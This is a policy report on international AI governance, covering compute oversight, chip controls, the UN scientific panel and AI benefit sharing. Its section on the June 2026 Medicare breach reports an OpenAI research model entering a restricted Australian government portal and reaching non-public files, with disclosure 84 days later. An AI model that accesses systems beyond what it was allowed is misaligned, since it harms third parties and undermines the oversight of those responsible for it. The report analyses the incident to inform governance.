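*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. Much of this requires no access to customers' secrets, since providers can use information they largely already have to tell how big a job is and whether it trains or runs a model. Providers can also restrict or shut off access at any stage, as *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* observes, whereas a company that has sold a chip cannot easily get it back.

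Heim and co-authors argue that internationalisation is key to making such oversight work, and the arbitrage factor explains why. A customer who wants to avoid oversight can rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require it. The customer could also divide the work among providers in several countries so that none of them handles a run large enough to report. Governments can prevent this only if they agree on what providers must record and are willing to share those records.

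Chip distribution is different because the few countries that dominate the supply chain can decide who receives advanced chips without consulting the rest of the world. Governments' aims also conflict. A country that withholds chips from a rival often means to set that rival back, so there is little common benefit for an international institution to provide. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that naive or badly scoped controls on compute can threaten privacy, cause economic harm and centralise power. Countries without chips have particular reason to worry about the centralisation of power. Supplier states do need each other's help to stop smuggling through third countries, which gives them a reason to cooperate among themselves but gives other countries little reason to join.

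MAGIC depended on both kinds of control, since cloud companies would block large training runs and members would withhold chips from states that stayed outside. The 2024 ratings support the cloud measure much better than the chip controls. But the cloud measure is not enough, because a country with sufficient chips could refuse to join, build its own data centres and train whatever it liked. The ban would therefore rely heavily on withholding chips, where Dennis and colleagues see less to gain from internationalisation. A small group of supplier countries might still enforce it, as in the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes. This could work, but the excluded countries would have little reason to see it as the collective project that MAGIC was meant to be.

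### The Medicare breach of June 2026

This report applies the framework to a case that came after it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government said the model had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patient or client records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this was far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

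Emails and text messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed that part of the delay occurred inside the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and OpenAI's statement, gives a timeline. The Hugging Face incident in July prompted OpenAI to review earlier training and evaluation work, and it found the activity in mid-August. Its email went to a public inbox. Staff read it the next day and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September.

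This was clearly an externality, because an American company ran the model and the damage fell on an Australian agency that had not chosen to use it. Australia can punish unauthorised access to a computer, but its regulators could not watch OpenAI's internal tests. A rule that covers only AI products on sale in Australia would not have applied to a research model either, although Australia might demand prompt disclosure from any company that sells other products there.

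Interoperability also matters. With a common form for reporting incidents, an agreed deadline and a named contact in each country, OpenAI would not have had to email a public inbox. Governance capacity matters less here because Australia has a well-funded signals agency, although a poorer country might have struggled to investigate such an email. Regulatory arbitrage does not apply, since there is no sign that OpenAI chose where to run the model to avoid Australian rules.

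The case therefore supports the strong rating for incident monitoring. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice the breach and nearly four more to send the email, and a duty to report, even with a strict deadline, would have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, the company needed better monitoring of its own agents, which belongs under risk management. Australia could also have arranged a properly staffed contact point without a treaty.

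### Weights, costs and incentives

The nine ratings cannot come from a simple count of factors. Data privacy seems to involve all four factors but is in the weaker group, while content provenance seems to depend mainly on two and is in the stronger group. The ratings must rest on judgements about how strong each factor is in each area, or about obstacles to agreement. Those judgements are open to dispute. For example, a country with few regulators might care most about capacity and rate bias mitigation higher because it lacks the staff to test imported systems for discrimination.

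The ratings also concern the benefits of international governance rather than the drawbacks in the paper's premise. Bengio and colleagues consider both. After listing the four factors, they add that international coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can lead to long negotiations. It can also leave countries less free to adapt their rules to local conditions.

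The Centre for Future Generations concludes that the four weaker areas should stay national or have less internationalisation, but low benefits alone don't justify that. A shared format for data provenance might do only a little good and still be worth having if it were easy to agree on. Common risk management protocols might do a great deal of good but take so many years to negotiate that developers had moved on. A government would need to estimate the time and effort agreement would take in each area before deciding where to begin.

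A safeguard that benefits the world may also not benefit the countries whose consent matters most. The United States produced 64.5 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2 per cent, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. In the numerical example above, the developer's country would lose 4 by requiring the safeguard on its own. It would agree only if it gained more than 4 in return, either from something other countries gave it or from the restraint they accepted. When there is an externality, a bargain could leave everyone better off, but the externality does not give the leading state a reason to act first. Competition makes the bargain harder because governments worry that a rival will gain more from it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself emphasises.

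Interoperability is more likely to persuade the leading states, because their companies sell worldwide and would rather pass one assessment than many. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that inconsistent regulation could slow AI development, and that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable rules. So common evaluations and risk management protocols have a fair chance of American support. Incident monitoring is less likely to get it, even though the factors strongly favour it, because companies in the leading countries would have to report most of the embarrassing failures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* expects at most limited opportunities for international cooperation.

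### One body or several

After states decide to share a task, they still have to choose an institution for it. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp ask how far a single global body should coordinate, oversee or regulate AI, and they treat this as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization handles most international trade rules, while many separate treaties and agencies deal with the environment. Matthijs Maas later co-authored the 2024 framework.

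A central body can keep rules consistent and prevent states from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them. A small country also needs fewer diplomats to follow one organisation than ten. But a central body may be slow, and a mistake in its design would affect everything it does. It also has to choose between strict rules that few states accept and weak rules that most would accept.

Advocates of several institutions also make a political argument. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, think ambitious new AI bodies do not fit geopolitical and institutional realities. Kerry and colleagues at Brookings favour distributed governance, in which existing initiatives perform different functions and adapt as needs change. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly thinks AI is too varied for one global body to handle alone. It notes that the UN advisory body, whose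 agenda Hausenloy and Dennis had tried to shape, assumed in its preliminary report of December 2023 that there would be multiple institutions.

The nine ratings fit this second view better, because the tasks need different participants and it would be strange to make them all wait for one treaty. A content provenance standard needs phone makers and social platform owners. Oversight of compute providers has to begin with the countries that host large data centres, and evaluations depend on a few technical institutes.

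The tasks depend on one another, though. Evaluators need incident reports to know which failures to test for, and developers need the test results to revise their risk management. If separate bodies do this work, someone has to make sure they share the information. The Medicare email took five days to get from one Australian agency to another, and an international network would have many more such transfers.

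## Shared scientific assessment and benefit sharing, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 framework sorted many governance tasks by how much states gain from sharing them. Dennis also worked with other co-authors on two international arrangements in more detail. One would give governments a common account of what AI can do and what might go wrong, and the other would give more countries a share of AI's benefits.

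*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) considers who should write a shared scientific assessment of those risks. The paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Hadrien Pouget and Dennis contributed equally, and the 22 other authors did not have to agree with every point.

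The paper starts from the view that governments need a shared understanding of AI's risks before they can act together. Hausenloy and Dennis reasoned similarly in 2023, when they judged a small IPCC-like panel the best first step for the UN. The new paper calls shared scientific understanding a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but not a guarantee of it. Three fields are weak evidence that it is necessary, but the weaker claim that states bargain more easily when they agree on the facts is enough to justify the effort.

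### Why the 2024 paper wanted two reports

Pouget and colleagues doubted that any one organisation could do the job. A report confined to advanced AI would frustrate governments more worried about missing out on the technology, including China, France and many poorer countries. A report on everything would take longer and give states more to disagree about. Peer review is the usual guarantee of quality, but AI researchers often publish important work without it, and companies keep much of the latest data to themselves. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped draft, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken it. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise.

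Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two reports. The UN and its member states would write a broad report over several years, covering both benefits and risks. Another body would publish a narrower report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems, and independent academics would control its text.

Pouget and colleagues compare three existing bodies as models for the UN report. At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This helps the findings enter national policy, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. At IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, governments set the scope and approve the summary with less line-by-line scrutiny. IPBES also accepts evidence from outside academic journals, including indigenous knowledge. At UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, governments supply data and comment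 on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues prefer something like the IPCC but admit that this may be too ambitious. They think the UNSCEAR model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee stays away from the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

The annual report had a predecessor, a scientific report on advanced AI that the British government commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio led it and had full editorial control. Pouget and colleagues wanted to find the report a permanent home while preserving this independence, and they rated three candidates.

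| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, so they know the subject well, but in 2024 only ten countries and the EU had committed to creating one, and China was not among them. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has long produced annual expert reports, but could hardly include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, is less politically contentious, but much of its funding is tied to individual projects. Pouget and colleagues call these ratings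 initial indications and do not say which body is best. They would not give the annual report to the UN, which they expected to achieve less technical depth, but they thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable option if states could manage only one report.

Each report would draw on the other through a formal agreement, shared advisers and joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other. The paper also suggests that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' confidential data and anonymise it before scientists use it. The annual report would benefit most from this, because companies know things about the newest models that a literature review would not find.

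### What the UN built instead

The UN had already planned its own panel when Pouget and colleagues published this advice, and drafts of the Global Digital Compact included it. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the panel to the Secretary-General's AI advisory body, whose recommendation member states adopted in the compact in September 2024. Pouget and colleagues could therefore have influenced at most the panel's design, which went against their advice on the main points.

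The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. They issue one report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics.

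The scope is as broad as Pouget and colleagues wanted for the UN. But scientists write the report every year, and the resolution gives governments no chance to approve the text. The process therefore most resembles UNSCEAR's, the model Pouget and colleagues had considered less suitable. The annual schedule also leaves less time for review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the much longer cycles of the IPCC and IPBES allow extensive review of drafts.

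Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 states. Robert Trager had been a core contributor to the 2024 paper, and this proposal would have kept some of the political involvement in that paper without letting a single government hold up a sentence. The General Assembly chose a panel of individuals with no such council.

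The same resolution established a separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It meets once a year for up to two days, and states, companies, researchers and civil society discuss subjects from safety to open-source models. The forum cannot bind anyone, and its main output is a summary by two co-chairs. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that the summary carries less political weight because states do not negotiate it.

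Meanwhile the British-led report continued as the International AI Safety Report, with a further edition in 2026. It still concentrates on general-purpose AI. Bengio leads it and also co-chairs the UN panel. The 2024 paper presented some overlap in personnel as a good way to coordinate the two reports, but on the assumption that they would do different jobs. Both reports are now produced quickly by scientists, and there is no slower report that governments help to write.

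### The first year of the panel and the Dialogue

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, less than a week before the first Dialogue. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety, and a first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Its central warning is that governments that wait for conclusive evidence before they regulate AI may wait too long. Brookings highlights the findings that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, and that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

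The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, 30 short of the UN's full membership. The summary calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for developing countries to gain the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as use it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds that the wide participation that makes the process legitimate also makes it hard for states to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

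At a Brookings meeting later in July, several experts saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence AI governance. They also thought the panel's report had widened the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the talks abstract and could not see where they would lead.

The sharpest criticism concerns the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' interests. Under the resolution, candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, but nothing obliges the UN to publish these disclosures, which helps to explain why the report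 doesn't include them. The critics don't allege that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating it.

They also complain that the report plays down disagreement among its members, and that it warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models while drawing heavily on developers' evidence. That reliance is hard to avoid when companies hold so much of the data. The trusted intermediaries proposed in 2024 might have reduced it, but the resolution contains nothing similar.

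In 2024, Pouget and colleagues feared that a report led by scientists at the UN would dilute the discussion of AI's risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Tucker and colleagues also think the panel gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms existing systems already cause. On this evidence, the fear of dilution was misplaced. Whether the panel has lost legitimacy is harder to judge after one preliminary report.

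The International AI Safety Report has had the clearest influence on law so far. California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which the Brookings discussion covered, draw partly on the report, and participants observed that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. Neither government had to approve the report line by line first. Pouget and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, citing the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change that influenced the UN's work without any formal link to it.

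Some critics think the UN has built the wrong thing. The Manushya Foundation, a civil-society group, calls the panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already cover the subject. In a PassBlue opinion essay, *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, Gabriel Accascina argues that the UN studies the effects of AI but has no staff where companies build and test it. Accascina proposes a small UN unit to evaluate models, starting with the voluntary access that developers already give to Britain and the United States. Such a unit could produce evidence that a panel restricted to existing research cannot, but it would need the consent of the companies and, in practice, of the governments that host them.

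The resolution does not guarantee that either body will last. The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs must try to get states to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

### Three reasons to share AI's benefits

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. For many states, then, the main question about AI is how to get more of it, and Dennis had co-written a long analysis of that question the year before.

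*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a GovAI report whose primary authors were Dennis, Sam Manning and Stephen Clare, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up access to AI's economic and social benefits in other countries. It finds that calls for benefit sharing have three motives, which can conflict.

The first is inclusive growth. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. That is about 21 per cent of $1,145, the highest average income per person a country can have and still count as low-income. About a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. AI could also take away poorer countries' current advantage in labour-intensive work.

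Another motive is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. A government whose hospitals and schools run on foreign AI may have little say in how the systems work. Cheap access to foreign AI would be enough if growth were the only goal, but it could make this dependence worse.

The third motive is geopolitical. Leading states can use benefits to win allies and markets, or offer them in return for accepting safety standards, much as MAGIC would have rewarded its members. Sharing might also ease competition by making it less harmful to lose the race. However, the report cites models in which sharing technology intensifies the race, because a competitor that is behind has more reason to compete once it catches up a little.

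### Resources, access or money

One approach is to share the compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods needed to develop AI. For example, several states could fund a common pool of computing power or pay for cloud credits for developers in poorer countries. The main advantage is that local developers could build systems for local languages, crops and diseases. *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), a paper by Sumaya Nur Adan and others including Dennis, makes a similar case for systems that fit a country's own needs. The main risk is misuse, since the same computers could help someone develop a cyberweapon. More developers at the frontier could also put pressure on everyone to cut back on safety testing. Computing power is of little use without engineers and electricity, so donors may have to provide those as well.

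Sharing access to finished models spares recipients the expense of developing their own. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for other services. In their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis consider access relatively tractable, and it suits companies that want new customers. But wider access also reaches people who would misuse a powerful model. Customers in rich countries could also disguise their location to get the lower price, and companies that already lose money on their services may not want to cut prices further.

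The last approach is to share money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a sizeable fraction of world output. One per cent of world output is more than a trillion dollars, so a company could make this promise today at almost no immediate cost. Cash is the most flexible benefit because recipients can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more than AI. The main risk is that the money never arrives. Shareholders may object once the sums become real, and governments have a poor record with similar promises. Only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Receiving money also gives a country little influence over AI.

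Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures, such as internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming. They suggest negotiating more ambitious schemes in forums such as the Global Dialogue and the series of AI summits. (Dennis also co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.) Participants in the Dialogue have since discussed the gap between countries at length, but the Dialogue has no funds to distribute and cannot commit anyone else's money.

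### Whether sharing changes who is in charge

All three approaches let the companies and governments that control advanced AI decide what to give. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that benefit sharing is therefore likely to reinforce the concentration of power. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually have not received a fair share of the resulting products. They think competition between the United States and China adds to the problem because each can use AI to draw other countries to its side.

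The GovAI report anticipates much of this. It warns that a leading state could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions, or wait until a country depends on its models and then threaten to cut off access. Even safety conditions set in good faith can entrench inequality, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did between states with and without nuclear weapons. The report proposes mechanisms to hold donors to their promises and a role for recipient countries in designing the schemes. It also proposes "sharing governance", which means including poorer countries in wider decisions about AI. It cites UN figures showing that 118 countries took part in none of seven major international AI initiatives. It also cites *Voice and Access in AI*, which argues that many countries lack the influence and resources to participate.

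This reply is only partly convincing, because a seat in the negotiations helps a country explain what it needs but gives it nothing to withhold if the others refuse. The report concedes that international promises often lack robust enforcement. Wiaterek and Snoeij look for bargaining power instead, and suggest that India could demand better terms because AI companies want to enter its huge market. That may work for India, but a small country would probably need to bargain as part of a group.

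The danger of dependence became more concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department compelled Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. About two weeks into the suspension, according to PassBlue, the department allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use the company's most capable model again. Countries that relied on the models lost access, though there is no sign that Washington meant to coerce them. Brookings reports that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance about future access.

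A model that anyone can download avoids this problem, because nobody can take back the copies. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing such models than through diplomatic commitments. But nobody can recall a dangerous model either, which is why Hausenloy and Dennis argued in 2023 for halting open releases of frontier models. The benefit-sharing report suggests that developers at first keep frontier models on their own servers and control how customers use them. This makes misuse easier to stop but leaves recipients dependent on a supplier that can switch the service off.
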